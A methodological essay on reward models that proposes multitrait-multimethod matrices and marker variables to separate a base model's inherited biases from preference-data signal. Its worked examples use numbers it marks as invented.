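When a reward model disagrees with a human label, it is harder to tell which is wrong if a second language model agrees with the reward model. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) found many such cases among the 160,800 pairs in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset.

They compared two DeBERTa-based reward models from the open-source project OpenAssistant. One was trained on three datasets, and the other on those three plus HH-RLHF. Adding HH-RLHF raised agreement with that dataset's labels from 57 to 74 percent. It also made the model favor harmless responses, as its developers wanted. All else being equal, the first model scored harmless responses 0.85 points lower than harmful ones, while the second scored them 2.09 points higher.

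The second model still disagreed with 26 percent of the labels, even though it had trained on this dataset. To investigate, Revel and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo judge whether each response was helpful and whether it was harmless, and worked out from this which response it favored:

| Reward model's agreement with the human label | Share of pairs | GPT-4 agreed with the human |
|---|---|---|
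| Agreed with and without HH-RLHF training | 48% | 86% |
| Agreed only with HH-RLHF training | 26% | 74% |
| Agreed only without HH-RLHF training | 8% | 47% |
| Disagreed with and without HH-RLHF training | 18% | 34% |

On the pairs in the last row where GPT-4 favored one response, it agreed with the reward model about two-thirds of the time. The last column leaves out ties, where GPT-4 favored neither response, and these made up 73 percent of all pairs. If ties were equally common in every row, GPT-4 and the reward model both disagreed with the label on only about 5,000 of the pairs in the last row.

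One explanation is that the labels are noisy because the labelers chose carelessly or had to choose between nearly identical responses, and the two models were right. The many ties support this, and when Revel and colleagues read the pairs themselves, they often could not tell the responses apart.

The other explanation is shared model bias. Both models may have picked up similar ideas of helpfulness and harmlessness in pretraining that differ from what the labelers valued. Revel and colleagues suspect that the models share a representation but could not test this without the pretraining data. The reward model does have faults. Fein and colleagues later found that the same DeBERTa model favors long answers and agrees with mistaken users 63 percent of the time.

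The method used to infer GPT-4's preference may also have created some disagreements. That method put helpfulness first, so GPT-4 counted as disagreeing when a labeler chose a harmless but unhelpful response over a harmful but helpful one.

Both explanations can fit the published figures. The following calculation is not from *SEAL* and assumes that ties were equally common in every row. On the pairs where GPT-4 had a preference, the reward model agrees with the human 74 percent of the time, and GPT-4 does so 70 percent of the time. The two models agree with each other 77 percent of the time.

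| | Label noise | Shared model bias |
|---|---|---|
| Human is right | 80% | 100% |
| Reward model is right | 90% | 74% |
| GPT-4 is right | 84% | 70% |
| Both models are wrong | 2% | 16% |

The label noise column assumes all three make mistakes independently. The human and the reward model then agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 74 percent of the time. The other column assumes the human is always right, so the two models must be wrong together about twice as often as they would be by chance. Both columns produce the same three agreement rates, so the rates are consistent with either explanation.

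New human judgments could help distinguish label noise from shared bias. Several people would follow the original instructions and, without seeing the original labels, judge the pairs on which both models disagreed with the label. Each judge would agree with the models about 75 percent of the time if the label noise column is right, and almost never if the shared bias column is right. A result in between would suggest a mixture, and pairs that consistently split the judges may have no right answer.

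As a second test, developers could replace the disputed labels with ones that several people had confirmed, then retrain the reward model from the same base. If it still ranked many of those pairs incorrectly, label noise on those pairs could not be the reason. Training a different base on the corrected labels would then show whether the errors depend on the base. Asking a third language model to settle the disputed pairs would take less work but be less informative, since it might have the same bias as the other two.

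## How would a multitrait-multimethod design separate the two?

Two judges can agree because both are right or because both make the same mistake, and agreement rates alone could not show which was true of GPT-4 and the reward model. Psychologists have the same problem with questionnaires. If people who describe themselves as cheerful also describe themselves as hard-working, the two traits may go together, or some people may just rate themselves highly on everything.

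A multitrait-multimethod (MTMM) design measures several traits, each by several methods, and compares the correlations. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, called the table of these correlations an MTMM matrix. To study reward models this way, researchers could treat preference datasets as the traits and base models as the methods. Nobody appears to have published such a study, so the design below is a proposal, and the numbers in its worked example are invented.

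### The matrix and its criteria

Campbell and Fiske call every test a "trait-method unit". Its scores vary partly because people differ on the trait and partly because they respond differently to the method, such as an interview or a multiple-choice form. A single test cannot separate the two influences, and neither can several tests that all use the same method. Separating them requires at least two traits and two methods.

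One of their examples comes from a 1957 study by Burwen and Campbell, who measured the attitudes of 57 people toward their father, their boss and their peers. They measured each attitude once in an interview and once with a checklist of descriptive traits:

| | Interview: father | Interview: boss | Interview: peers | Checklist: father | Checklist: boss | Checklist: peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
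| Interview: father | | | | | | |
| Interview: boss | 0.64 | | | | | |
| Interview: peers | 0.65 | 0.76 | | | | |
| Checklist: father | **0.40** | 0.08 | 0.09 | (0.24) | | |
| Checklist: boss | 0.19 | **−0.10** | −0.03 | 0.23 | (0.34) | |
| Checklist: peers | 0.27 | 0.11 | **0.23** | 0.21 | 0.45 | (0.55) |

The bold numbers are correlations between measures of the same attitude taken by two different methods. Campbell and Fiske call these the validity diagonal. The numbers in parentheses are reliabilities, which measure how well a measure agrees with a near-identical version of itself. The matrix has no reliabilities for the interview.

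One of Campbell and Fiske's four criteria is convergent validity, which means that different methods of measuring a trait agree, so the bold numbers should be clearly above zero. With 57 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.26 to be statistically significant, and only the one for attitude toward the father does.

The other criteria concern discriminant validity, which means that a measure does not simply pick up some other trait. Each bold number should be higher than the correlations in its row and column that share neither trait nor method. The attitude toward the father passes, since 0.40 is higher than all four of these correlations, the largest of which is 0.27. The attitude toward peers narrowly fails, since 0.23 is lower than the same 0.27.

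A bold number should also be higher than the correlations between different traits measured by the same method. The 0.40 for father is higher than the checklist correlations of 0.23 and 0.21 but well below the interview correlations of 0.64 and 0.65. Finally, the pattern of correlations between traits should be the same throughout the matrix. Attitudes toward boss and peers have the highest correlation within each method but, on average, the lowest across the two methods.

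Much of the 0.64 correlation between attitudes toward father and boss seems to come from measuring both by interview. When one is measured by interview and the other by checklist, the correlations are only 0.08 and 0.19. The checklist's low reliability explains some of this drop, but correcting for it would raise them only to about 0.16 and 0.33. A researcher who had only the interviews might have taken the 0.64 as evidence of a general attitude toward authority.

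In most of the matrices that Campbell and Fiske found, method variance was larger than trait variance. In seven later analyses of MTMM data, summarized in *Common Method Bias* (Podsakoff, Podsakoff and colleagues, 2024), traits accounted for an average of 41 percent of the variance, methods for 24 percent and random error for 33 percent.

### Replacing people with responses

In a study of reward models, each row of data would be a response, where a survey would have a person, and each column would hold one reward model's scores. *Evaluating the quality of survey and administrative data with generalized multitrait-multimethod models* (2015) defines a method factor as bias that differs between subjects but is common to everything measured by the same method. Here the method is the base, and its bias would raise the scores of some responses and lower those of others. A base that raised every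 score equally would not affect the correlations.

The design needs at least two bases and two datasets, and three of each would be better. Researchers would use the same recipe to train a reward model for every combination of base and dataset, score the same responses with all of them, and standardize the scores within each prompt. Three bases and three datasets give nine reward models and 36 pairwise correlations. Nine of these are between models that share only their data, nine between models that share only their base, and 18 between models that share neither.

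| The two reward models share | Place in the matrix | What can make them agree |
|---|---|---|
| Base and data, with different seeds | Reliability | Everything except chance in training |
| Data only | Validity diagonal | The data, and whatever all the models have in common |
| Base only | Different traits, same method | The base, and whatever all the models have in common |
| Neither | Different traits, different methods | Only what all the models have in common |

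The grid of reward models from *RewardBench 2* has this crossed structure, but the earlier analysis of it used accuracy, which can hide disagreement about individual responses.

Campbell and Fiske recommend including traits that should be unrelated, because overlap between traits makes the matrix harder to interpret. Two preference datasets that both reward thorough, polite answers would overlap a great deal. Datasets also differ in ways that have nothing to do with what people value, such as formatting errors or which language models wrote the responses. To avoid this, researchers could have people label the same response pairs twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, so that the two datasets differ only in their labels.

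Treating the base as the method is only a convention, though it suggests that the base's influence is an error. Campbell and Fiske show that traits and methods can be swapped, using data on two tests from the 1930s. One test was meant to measure social intelligence and the other mental alertness, and both had subtests of memory, comprehension and vocabulary. When they treated social intelligence as a trait and the subtests as methods, they found no evidence that social intelligence was a separate ability. When they treated comprehension and vocabulary as traits and the two tests as methods, both traits showed some validity.

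For this reason, Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, recommend giving traits and methods equal status. This suits reward models because what comes from the base may include knowledge of arithmetic as well as a leaning toward certain values.

### A worked example

Suppose that each standardized score is the sum of four independent parts:

score = C + D + B + E.

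C is what all the reward models share, D depends on the dataset, B depends on the base, and E is the remainder. The variance of a standardized score is 1, so the variances of the four parts add up to 1.

Take two reward models trained on dataset 1 from bases 1 and 2. Because the parts are independent, only those that appear in both scores contribute to the correlation:

correlation of (C + D₁ + B₁ + E) and (C + D₁ + B₂ + E′) = var(C) + var(D).

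The same reasoning applies to the other pairs. Suppose the average correlations are 0.60 for models that share only their data, 0.50 for models that share only their base, and 0.30 for models that share neither. Then

var(C) + var(D) = 0.60

var(C) + var(B) = 0.50

var(C) = 0.30.

Subtracting the last line from the other two gives var(D) = 0.30 and var(B) = 0.20, which leaves var(E) = 1 − 0.30 − 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.20. In this invented example, the dataset accounts for 30 percent of the variation in scores, the base for 20 percent, the common part for 30 percent and the remainder for 20 percent.

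The matrix would meet Campbell and Fiske's criteria because models with the same data correlate at 0.60, compared with 0.50 for models that share only a base and 0.30 for models that share nothing. But the base accounts for a fifth of the variation, so meeting the criteria does not mean that the base has little influence.

As in the earlier analysis of accuracy scores, the remaining variance includes both chance and interaction, and repeated runs would separate them. If two runs of the same combination with different seeds correlated at 0.90, chance would account for 0.10 of the variance and the interaction for the other 0.10.

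If a developer trains reward models from four bases on the same data and averages their scores, the variances of C and D stay at 0.30 each, while those of B and E fall to a quarter of their size, or 0.05 each. The total falls to 0.70, so the base's share drops from 20 to 7 percent and the common part's share rises from 30 to 43 percent.

Data reproduced by Campbell and Fiske provide a check on the method. They come from a test of mechanical and electrical knowledge that used both verbal and pictorial questions. The average correlation is 0.56 for the same subject in different forms, 0.635 for different subjects in the same form, and 0.47 when both differ. Subtracting as before gives 0.09 for the subject, 0.165 for the form and 0.47 for the common part, or 12, 23 and 65 percent of their 0.725 total. The psychologist Vernon used another approximate method and estimated 11.5, 21.5 and 61 percent.

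Campbell and Fiske stress that the figures for subject and form are minimums. The subject's share covers only how mechanical and electrical knowledge differ, and the form's share covers only how verbal and pictorial questions differ. The large common part could be general workshop experience, which the test should measure, or unwanted skill with the multiple-choice format.

Likewise, in the invented reward models, the base accounts for at least 20 percent of the variation and the data for at least 30 percent, but the correlations do not show whether the base or the data produced the common 30 percent. The data's share may not all be preference signal either.

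### Attributes as traits

The traits could also be attributes of a response, such as helpfulness and verbosity. People would rate the same responses on each attribute, and researchers would train a separate reward model for each attribute from each base. The matrix would show whether reward models from different bases give similar helpfulness scores, and whether helpfulness scores tend to track verbosity for any base. This version is closer to what Campbell and Fiske had in mind, since a preference dataset mixes everything its labelers valued.

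The difficulty is the halo effect, in which people who like something tend to rate it highly on every attribute. In 1920 the psychologist E. L. Thorndike suspected a halo effect because ratings of teachers' intelligence correlated at 0.63 with ratings of their voice quality. But a high correlation doesn't prove a halo effect, because two attributes may really go together.

Campbell and Fiske give a clearer example from a study of 166 people. Peer ratings of intelligence and effort correlated at 0.66, while objective measures of the same traits correlated at only 0.10. The objective measure of effort correlated slightly more with rated intelligence (0.46) than with rated effort (0.40).

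If ratings of helpfulness and verbosity contain a halo effect, every reward model trained on them can learn it, whatever its base. The two attributes would then correlate both within and between bases, as they would if longer answers really were more helpful. The halo would appear in the matrix as overlap between the traits, not as method variance.

A method that does not depend on the same ratings can help, such as counting words to measure verbosity. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) compared ratings of how verbose 25 language models were with the average length of their responses. The correlation was 0.44 for human ratings and 0.87 for ratings by AI judges. The AI judges seem to have treated verbosity as little more than length, while people also responded to something else. Helpfulness cannot be measured with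 an equally simple count.

Statistical corrections for halo are fragile. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined human and AI scoring of essays on several traits. Both kinds of rater produced high raw correlations between traits, largely because good writers do well on most traits. The researchers therefore calculated a "residual halo", the correlation left after a statistical model accounted for differences between the essays. For the same human raters, it ranged from 0.00 to 0.26 when the model included only them, and from 0.36 to 0.59 when it also included the AI judges.

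Preventing halo is probably easier than correcting it. Campbell and Fiske describe a study of 125 people in which observers rated popularity and expansiveness (liking many other people) in one task. The two ratings correlated at 0.84 in one setting and 0.73 in another. When the researchers derived the two scores from separate tasks, the correlation was 0.47. Each person who labels responses for a reward model could likewise rate only one attribute. Researchers should also train a separate reward model for each attribute, because a single model that outputs several scores uses the same internal features for all of them.

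### Factor models

Subtracting average correlations treats all bases alike and all datasets alike. Factor models let each reward model depend on its base and its data to a different degree. The most general one, known as the model of correlated traits and correlated methods, describes the score of a reward model with base b and dataset d as

score = λ · T_d + γ · M_b + e.

T_d is a factor for the dataset, M_b is a factor for the base, and e is the remainder. The loadings λ and γ can differ between reward models. Dataset factors can correlate with one another, and so can base factors, but by assumption no dataset factor correlates with a base factor.

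According to Marsh and colleagues, this model comes closest to the original idea but often fails in practice, even on simulated data built to fit it. The estimation may not converge, or it may produce impossible results such as negative variances. In *Confirmatory Factor Analyses of Multitrait-Multimethod Data*, Marsh and Bailey fitted it to 255 matrices from real data and 180 from simulated data. They reached a proper solution for only 24 percent of the real matrices and 22 percent of the simulated ones.

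The worked example shows one reason. Suppose that all reward models have the same λ and γ, that any two datasets correlate at φ_T, and that any two bases correlate at φ_M. The three average correlations then give three equations:

same data: λ² + γ²φ_M = 0.60

same base: λ²φ_T + γ² = 0.50

neither: λ²φ_T + γ²φ_M = 0.30.

There are four unknowns, so many solutions fit perfectly. These are two of them:

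| | Common part assigned to the data | Common part assigned to the bases |
|---|---|---|
| Variance from the dataset factor (λ²) | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Variance from the base factor (γ²) | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Correlation between datasets (φ_T) | 0.50 | 0 |
| Correlation between bases (φ_M) | 0 | 0.60 |

The preference data matter three times as much as the base in one solution, while the base matters more in the other. Real loadings are never exactly equal, and their differences can in principle identify a single solution. But if the loadings are nearly equal, small errors in the correlations can move the estimates from one solution to the other.

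A small matrix makes this worse. Two bases and two datasets give six correlations but ten unknowns (eight loadings and two factor correlations). Three of each give 36 correlations and 24 unknowns. *Nonconvergence/Improper Solution Problems* investigated too few measures per factor and data that do not quite fit the model as possible causes of failure.

The correlated uniqueness model avoids the problem by removing the method factors. It lets the remainders of two reward models correlate only if the models share a base. In Marsh and Bailey's comparison, this model reached a proper solution for 99 percent of the matrices from real data and 96 percent of the simulated ones.

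The correlated uniqueness model is stable, but it assumes that different bases have nothing in common. In the example, it would give the first of the two solutions and assign 60 percent of the variance to the preference data. If the common part really came from the bases, the true figure would be 30 percent. Lance, Noble and Scullen (2002), in *A critique of the correlated trait-correlated method and correlated uniqueness models*, prefer the general model despite its convergence problems and treat correlated uniqueness as a fallback.

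Another model has one fewer method factor than there are methods, because researchers choose one base as the reference and give it no factor. The factors for the other bases describe how their scores differ from those of the reference. This model addresses a narrower question, such as how Gemma-based reward models differ from Llama-based ones trained on the same data. The reference base's leanings count as part of the trait, so the results depend on which base the researchers choose.

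In a study of attributes, the reference method could be fresh human ratings of the same responses instead of a base. Each base's factor would then measure how that base departs from the ratings. This only works if the raters don't share the models' errors.

Marsh and colleagues say experts have not agreed on the best model for analyzing multitrait-multimethod data. They propose returning to Campbell and Fiske's criteria, but applying them to correlations corrected for measurement error and testing each criterion statistically. This requires several measures of every combination of trait and method. For reward models, these could be several training runs of each combination of base model and preference data.

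### Do reward models fit the assumptions?

The assumption that methods are independent is doubtful for reward models. Developers train most base models on overlapping web text, and some base models are derived directly from others. Campbell and Fiske point out that overlap between methods raises every correlation between them, including those on the validity diagonal.

Suppose the bases in the worked example are related, so that half of the base's variance of 0.20 is the same in all of them. Models that share only their base would still correlate at 0.50, but the correlation would rise to 0.70 for models that share only their data and to 0.40 for models that share neither. Subtracting 0.40 from the other two correlations gives the correct 0.30 for the data but only 0.10 for the base, because the calculation counts the other 0.10 in the common part. Related bases therefore make the inherited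 prior look smaller than it is.

*A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor–Judge Error Correlation* (Sunkavalli, 2026) suggests a remedy for panels of AI judges that could carry over to reward models. It adds a separate factor for each model family, shared only by judges from that family. It estimates the factor's contribution as how much higher the average covariance is between judges from the same family than between judges from different families. In simulations with six judges from three families, the test detected a family effect in 100 of 100 datasets at every strength tried, and falsely detected one in 4 of 100 datasets that had none.

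The approach can't detect an influence that all families share. Real panels also may not fit the basic model, in which judges differ only by independent errors and every pair therefore has the same covariance. Sunkavalli tested a panel of human raters and a panel of AI judges from six providers, and neither had equal covariances. The worked example makes a similar simplification by giving all pairs of the same kind the same correlation.

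The data and the base may not be independent either. The developer of an instruction-tuned base may already have trained it on preference pairs like those in one of the datasets. Similarly, in one of Campbell and Fiske's examples, staff members who rated psychology students had already seen the students' ratings of themselves and their teammates, which may have inflated the agreement between the two sets of ratings. Using pretrained-only bases would reduce the overlap in training data, although reward models built on them are less accurate.

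The worked example also assumes that the effects of base and data add together. Changing the base might instead weaken every correlation by the same proportion. Models that share neither base nor data would then correlate at the product of the other two correlations, 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30. The invented correlations fit both explanations equally well.

A less closely related base would help to decide between them. Suppose reward models built on a third base correlate at only 0.40 with those built on the first when both are trained on the same data. If the effects add up, the correlation should be 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10 when they are trained on different data. If changing the base weakens correlations proportionally, it should be 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20.

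Interactions can also be specific to one dataset. In the toy reward model, the base affected rankings with one dataset but not with the other. Two bases might correlate at 0.80 on one dataset and 0.40 on another, and the average of 0.60 would describe neither. Researchers should report the whole matrix as well as the averages.

The small number of base families limits what the design can show about bases in general. Three bases provide only three pairs to compare. Scoring thousands of responses can measure the correlation within each pair very precisely, but it can't show whether a fourth base would behave the same way.

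The choice of responses also affects the result. Campbell and Fiske warn that correlations fall when the people in a study hardly differ on a trait, and that the matrix is especially hard to interpret when this affects some traits more than others. If all the responses came from one strong assistant, they might be about equally harmless but vary widely in length. Reward models trained to prefer harmless responses would then seem to disagree with one another simply because the responses differed so little in harmlessness.

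### How close published research comes

Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinates of Capability*, propose an MTMM framework for evaluating language models. They represent a model's outputs as points in a space and divide any observed shift into a trait part, a method part and random error. Their methods are changes to the prompt, such as paraphrasing it, translating it or asking the model to play a role. The traits are stability, position (how close the outputs are to a reference) and the range of views the outputs cover.

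The researchers use the matrix to organize nine existing measures, but they do not fill it with data. They also depart from the original design by treating a method effect as a trait, since their measures of instability record how far an output moves when the method changes. They call the three traits independent, but only the correlations from a completed matrix could show whether the traits are.

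The largest study with data is *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), which tested 53 language models on 56 benchmarks and analyzed 48 of these. The models take the place of people, the concept a benchmark is supposed to measure is the trait, and the scoring format is the method. The design is not fully crossed because existing benchmarks do not cover every concept in every format.

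Format mattered more than concept in a regression that predicted how similarly two benchmarks rank the models. Sharing a format had a coefficient of 0.275, and sharing a concept had one of 0.138. When the researchers classified formats only by whether an AI judge scored the benchmark, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526, while the one for concept was close to zero. Bias benchmarks showed the same tendency, as scores for race and gender bias on the same benchmark correlated more strongly than scores for gender bias on different benchmarks.

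The study also found that accuracy on BBQ, a bias benchmark, correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, so BBQ may measure the wrong trait. BBQ presents ambiguous social situations, and the correct answer is often that the text doesn't give enough information. A model can fail by reasoning poorly as well as by relying on a stereotype, which may explain the correlation.

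Desai and colleagues did not control for general ability, which may raise correlations between all the benchmarks. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that ordinary factor models of benchmark scores tend to produce one dominant factor that mostly reflects the size of the language model. A study of reward models could have a similar problem if its bases differed in size, since two large bases might agree because of their size and not their pretraining text. Using bases of similar size would avoid this.

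Contreras compared three methods of measuring five traits in 25 language models. The models answered a questionnaire about their own behavior, and then people and AI judges rated samples of what they wrote. These are the correlations on the validity diagonal:

| Trait | Self-report and people | Self-report and AI judges | People and AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
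| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| **Average** | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

People and AI judges mostly agreed with each other, but the questionnaire results matched neither, even though the questionnaire was very reliable, with an internal consistency of at least 0.93 for every trait. Question format also had a large effect. Contreras asked about the same tendencies through direct statements and through short scenarios, and the resulting rankings of the language models were unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.07.

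Contreras also correlated the five traits with the Big Five, the standard set of human personality traits. None of the 25 correlations remained significant after correction for multiple testing. This is weak evidence that the traits are distinct, because with only 25 language models, even a correlation of 0.53 was not significant after correction.

On responsiveness, scores from the self-report questionnaire agreed much more with the AI judges' ratings than with people's ratings. Contreras treats this result as suggestive, but it illustrates why methods need to be independent. Language models produced both the self-reports and the AI judges' ratings, so the two may share a bias that people do not have.

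*Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) includes an MTMM matrix and tests reward models, but does not apply the matrix to the reward models. The matrix compares two ways of extracting psychological profiles from text, whose scores for the same traits had an average correlation of only 0.06. The reward model experiment separately checks whether scores change when the prompt includes a profile of the user.

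A first multitrait-multimethod matrix for reward models might not require any new training. Scoring one set of responses with the ten reward models from Malik and colleagues' grid would give 45 pairwise correlations, but only those between a Qwen model and a non-Qwen model would compare different model families.

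## What can a marker variable show about a reward model?

A multitrait-multimethod study of reward models needs at least two bases, and a developer may have only one. Survey researchers often face a similar limit, because most of their studies measure everything with a single questionnaire. They can add a marker variable, a measure that should be unrelated to the others. If it correlates with them anyway, the method of measurement is the likely cause, and the size of the correlation suggests how much the method inflates the correlations among the other measures.

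### Common method variance in surveys

Suppose employees rate how supportive their boss is and how often they help their colleagues, and the two ratings correlate. A supportive boss may make employees more helpful, or the ratings may correlate because each employee gave both of them in the same good mood or with the same habit of agreeing with questionnaire statements. Common method variance is the variation that measures share because researchers collected them in the same way.

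Podsakoff and colleagues examined 233 correlations from 59 meta-analyses. When one person supplied both measures, the correlations were on average 1.6 to 2.5 times as large as when different people supplied them. Some of this gap may exist because outsiders judge a person's attitudes less accurately, which lowers the correlations between sources. The layout of a questionnaire also affects correlations. In an experiment they cite, questions on unrelated subjects correlated at 0.04 when six places apart and at 0.09 when next to each other.

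Lindell and Whitney published the marker technique in 2001. Its formula follows from a simple model in which the method accounts for the same share m of the variance in every measure. If the remaining parts of two measures correlate at r_A, the observed correlation is

r = m + (1 − m) · r_A.

The marker has no real connection with the other measures, so its r_A is zero and its observed correlation, r_M, equals m. Replacing m with r_M and solving for r_A gives

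r_A = (r − r_M) / (1 − r_M).

If supportiveness and helping correlate at 0.45 and the marker correlates with them at 0.20, the adjusted correlation is 0.25 / 0.80, or about 0.31.

This formula ignores random error in the marker and assumes that the method affects every measure equally. Williams, Hartman and Cavazotte proposed a factor-analytic version in *Method Variance and Marker Variables* (2010) that avoids both problems. Researchers measure the marker with several questions, and the model treats what those questions have in common as a factor that can influence answers to every other question. They then compare models in which this influence is zero, equal for all questions, or free to differ. They use a further comparison to test whether the marker factor distorts the relationships between the variables of interest.

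### From questionnaires to reward models

For a reward model, the counterpart of a marker is a difference between answers that labelers have no preference about and that follows no pattern in the preference data. For example, two answers about an imaginary company might differ only in whether the company is named Tavoren or Melkist. Formality had this role in the toy reward model because the training pairs never varied it.

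If two reward models built on the same base but trained on different preference datasets both score the Tavoren answer higher, the base is the likely source, because neither model learned this preference from its dataset. Agreement on one pair of answers could be a coincidence, so researchers would use hundreds of pairs, record the gap between each model's two scores for every pair, and correlate one model's gaps with the other's. No published work seems to have used a marker variable on reward models, so this design is a proposal, and the numbers in the examples are invented.

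Suppose the gaps correlate at 0.70 on target items, which are pairs of ordinary answers to users' questions, and at 0.40 on marker items. The adjustment gives

(0.70 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.50.

On this estimate, the base accounts for 40 percent of the variance in each model's gaps, and the remaining parts correlate at 0.50. This correlation comes from what both models learned from the two datasets. It can include errors the datasets share, so it may not all be preference signal.

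The arrangement differs from Lindell and Whitney's only in that the marker is an extra set of items that the same two models score, rather than an extra survey question that the same people answer. The formula is unchanged, but it now assumes that the base has as much influence on marker items as on target items.

### Choosing and checking a marker

In 2009, Richardson, Simmering and Sturman set out three criteria for survey markers, which Podsakoff and colleagues repeat. Researchers should choose the marker in advance, it should have no theoretical connection with the variables of interest, and it should resemble them in content and format. All three apply to reward models too, where the third means that marker items should look like the responses the model normally scores.

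Researchers need to test whether people are indifferent to the marker. They could show the marker pairs to new labelers under the original instructions and check that each pair splits them about evenly. An even split on average is not enough, since half the pairs could split 90 to 10 one way and half 90 to 10 the other way. If 100 indifferent labelers judge each pair, between 40 and 60 of them should choose a given response in about 95 percent of the pairs.

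The preference data need a separate check because they can contain patterns that no labeler intended. Counting how often each option occurs in preferred and rejected responses would rule out the web addresses described earlier. An invented name that never occurs in the data passes this check automatically, but the data may still affect its score indirectly, for example by training the model to mark down foreign-looking words.

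Retraining can reveal such indirect effects. If two reward models with different bases agree more on the marker items when they are trained on the same dataset than when they are trained on different ones, the data are influencing the marker. This check needs a second base, which offsets some of the savings from using a marker. But once somebody has verified a set of marker items for a public dataset, other developers who use that dataset can reuse those items.

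A marker also has to be sensitive enough to detect the base's influence. Two training runs with the same base and data but different seeds should agree on the marker items. If they don't, the scores on those items are mostly noise, and a low marker correlation is not evidence for or against inheritance.

### Token frequency

The best-documented candidate is how common a word is. In their 2025 study of ten published reward models, Christian and colleagues tested whether a word's frequency in written and spoken English predicted its score as a one-word answer. They then repeated the test while accounting for sentiment, meaning how positive or negative the word is. The table gives the number of models that scored common words significantly higher:

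| Prompt asks for | Frequency alone | Accounting for sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| The best thing ever | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| The greatest thing ever | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| The worst thing ever | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Much of the effect on the first prompt therefore seems to arise because common words tend to be positive. On the prompt about the worst thing, where positive words are poor answers, accounting for sentiment made the preference for common words stronger. This preference is only a tendency, as one of the ten models scored "sonder", a word coined in 2012, higher than "hope".

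Christian and colleagues suggest that this preference comes from pretraining, but they did not test that. They compare it to the mere-exposure effect, the human tendency to like what is familiar. Labelers may also favor responses with familiar words, either because of this effect or because they have good reasons to prefer plain words. A reward model could then learn the preference from their labels, which is a weakness of using frequency as a marker.

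Frequency is also limited because base models learn from similar collections of text, so most have seen the same words often. Agreement about common words could reveal something that many bases share, but it would reveal little about how Llama differs from Gemma.

### Names, nonsense and length

Ordinary names are risky markers because they can signal gender, religion or ethnicity. Christian and colleagues found words for minority groups among the lowest-scoring answers to the question about the greatest thing ever. They suspect that such words appear disproportionately in unsafe or rejected training examples. A name's low score could have the same origin, in which case it would reflect the preference data and not the base.

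Invented names avoid most of these associations, as do choices between nonsense words, such as "blick" and "dask". The two options should have the same number of letters and tokens, so that neither wins because of its length or spelling. People may still find some sounds more pleasant than others, which is a reason to test each pair on labelers.

The base probably influences the score of a bare nonsense word more than that of an ordinary paragraph, as with the one-word answers discussed earlier. Placing the invented word inside an otherwise normal answer, as in the Tavoren example, reduces this problem. Matched pairs of this kind look like the most promising candidates here, although nobody has tested whether reward models score them consistently.

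Length is easy to measure and reward models often favor longer answers, but length is a poor marker because labelers respond to it too. If two reward models agree about length, both may have learned this from labelers, and subtracting their agreement would remove preference signal along with the inherited prior. A dataset in which longer answers win half the time would not solve this, since labelers may want detail on some prompts and brevity on others.

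### Does the base affect all items equally?

Critics of the marker technique doubt that a method affects every measure equally. Podsakoff and colleagues cite a study of 164 manufacturing plants in which three managers at each plant rated its market performance. Who gave the rating accounted for 4 percent of the variance for price but 25 percent for product quality. With a marker that resembled the price question, it would have seemed that who gave the rating hardly mattered.

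*Controlling for Method Bias* (Yetton, Sharma and Crawford, 2011) examined this assumption using studies of whether people use software they consider useful. Differences in how the studies measured usefulness and use explained 56.1 percent of the variation in the published correlations between the two. In one study, the lowest correlation was 0.05, between a complexity measure recorded by a computer system and a rating of managers' attitudes. The lowest correlation between two measures of the same types as the target variables was 0.40, so using 0.05 as the marker correlation would have corrected for almost no method bias.

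For reward models, the assumption fails predictably because the preference data add variance to target items but not to marker items. Suppose that on target items the base contributes 0.20 to the variance of the gaps, the preference data contribute 0.50, and chance in training contributes 0.30. If the base and data contributions are the same in both models, the models correlate at 0.20 + 0.50 = 0.70 on target items. On marker items, the data contribute nothing, so the total variance is 0.50 and the correlation is 0.20 / 0.50 = 0.40.

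The correlations are the same as in the first example, but here the base accounts for 20 percent of the variance on target items, rather than the 40 percent assumed in the formula. The correct adjusted value is (0.70 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.625, so the formula's result of 0.50 is too low. Researchers can correct this by dividing all of a model's gaps by the standard deviation of its gaps on the target items. They then replace the marker correlation in the formula with the covariance on the marker items, which is 0.20 here.

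That fixes the scale but still assumes that the base contributes the same amount of variance to both kinds of items. Yetton and colleagues recommend using at least two markers that should not correlate with each other and are measured in the same way as the target variables. For reward models, these could be invented names and the order of two equally good examples, both placed inside ordinary answers.

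The base can also influence some reward models more than others. A factor model can allow for this if there are at least three reward models with the same base. Give each model a loading λ, so that two models correlate on the marker items at the product of their loadings. If the three correlations are

λ₁λ₂ = 0.40, λ₁λ₃ = 0.48 and λ₂λ₃ = 0.30,

the loadings are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.6. The base then accounts for 64 percent of the marker variance in the first model but only 25 percent in the second. Leaving aside the problem of scale, the adjusted correlation between those two models on target items is

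(0.70 − 0.40) / √((1 − 0.64) · (1 − 0.25)) = 0.58.

Three correlations are just enough to calculate three loadings. Testing whether a single factor describes the base's influence would take a fourth model.

### Inheritance that a marker misses

Yetton and colleagues also found that even a well-matched marker doesn't remove a lot of the method bias. After they adjusted for the lowest correlation between measures of the same types, the choice of measures still explained 29.1 percent of the variation in the published correlations. They attribute the remaining bias to respondents and to interactions between respondents and methods, such as halo effects.

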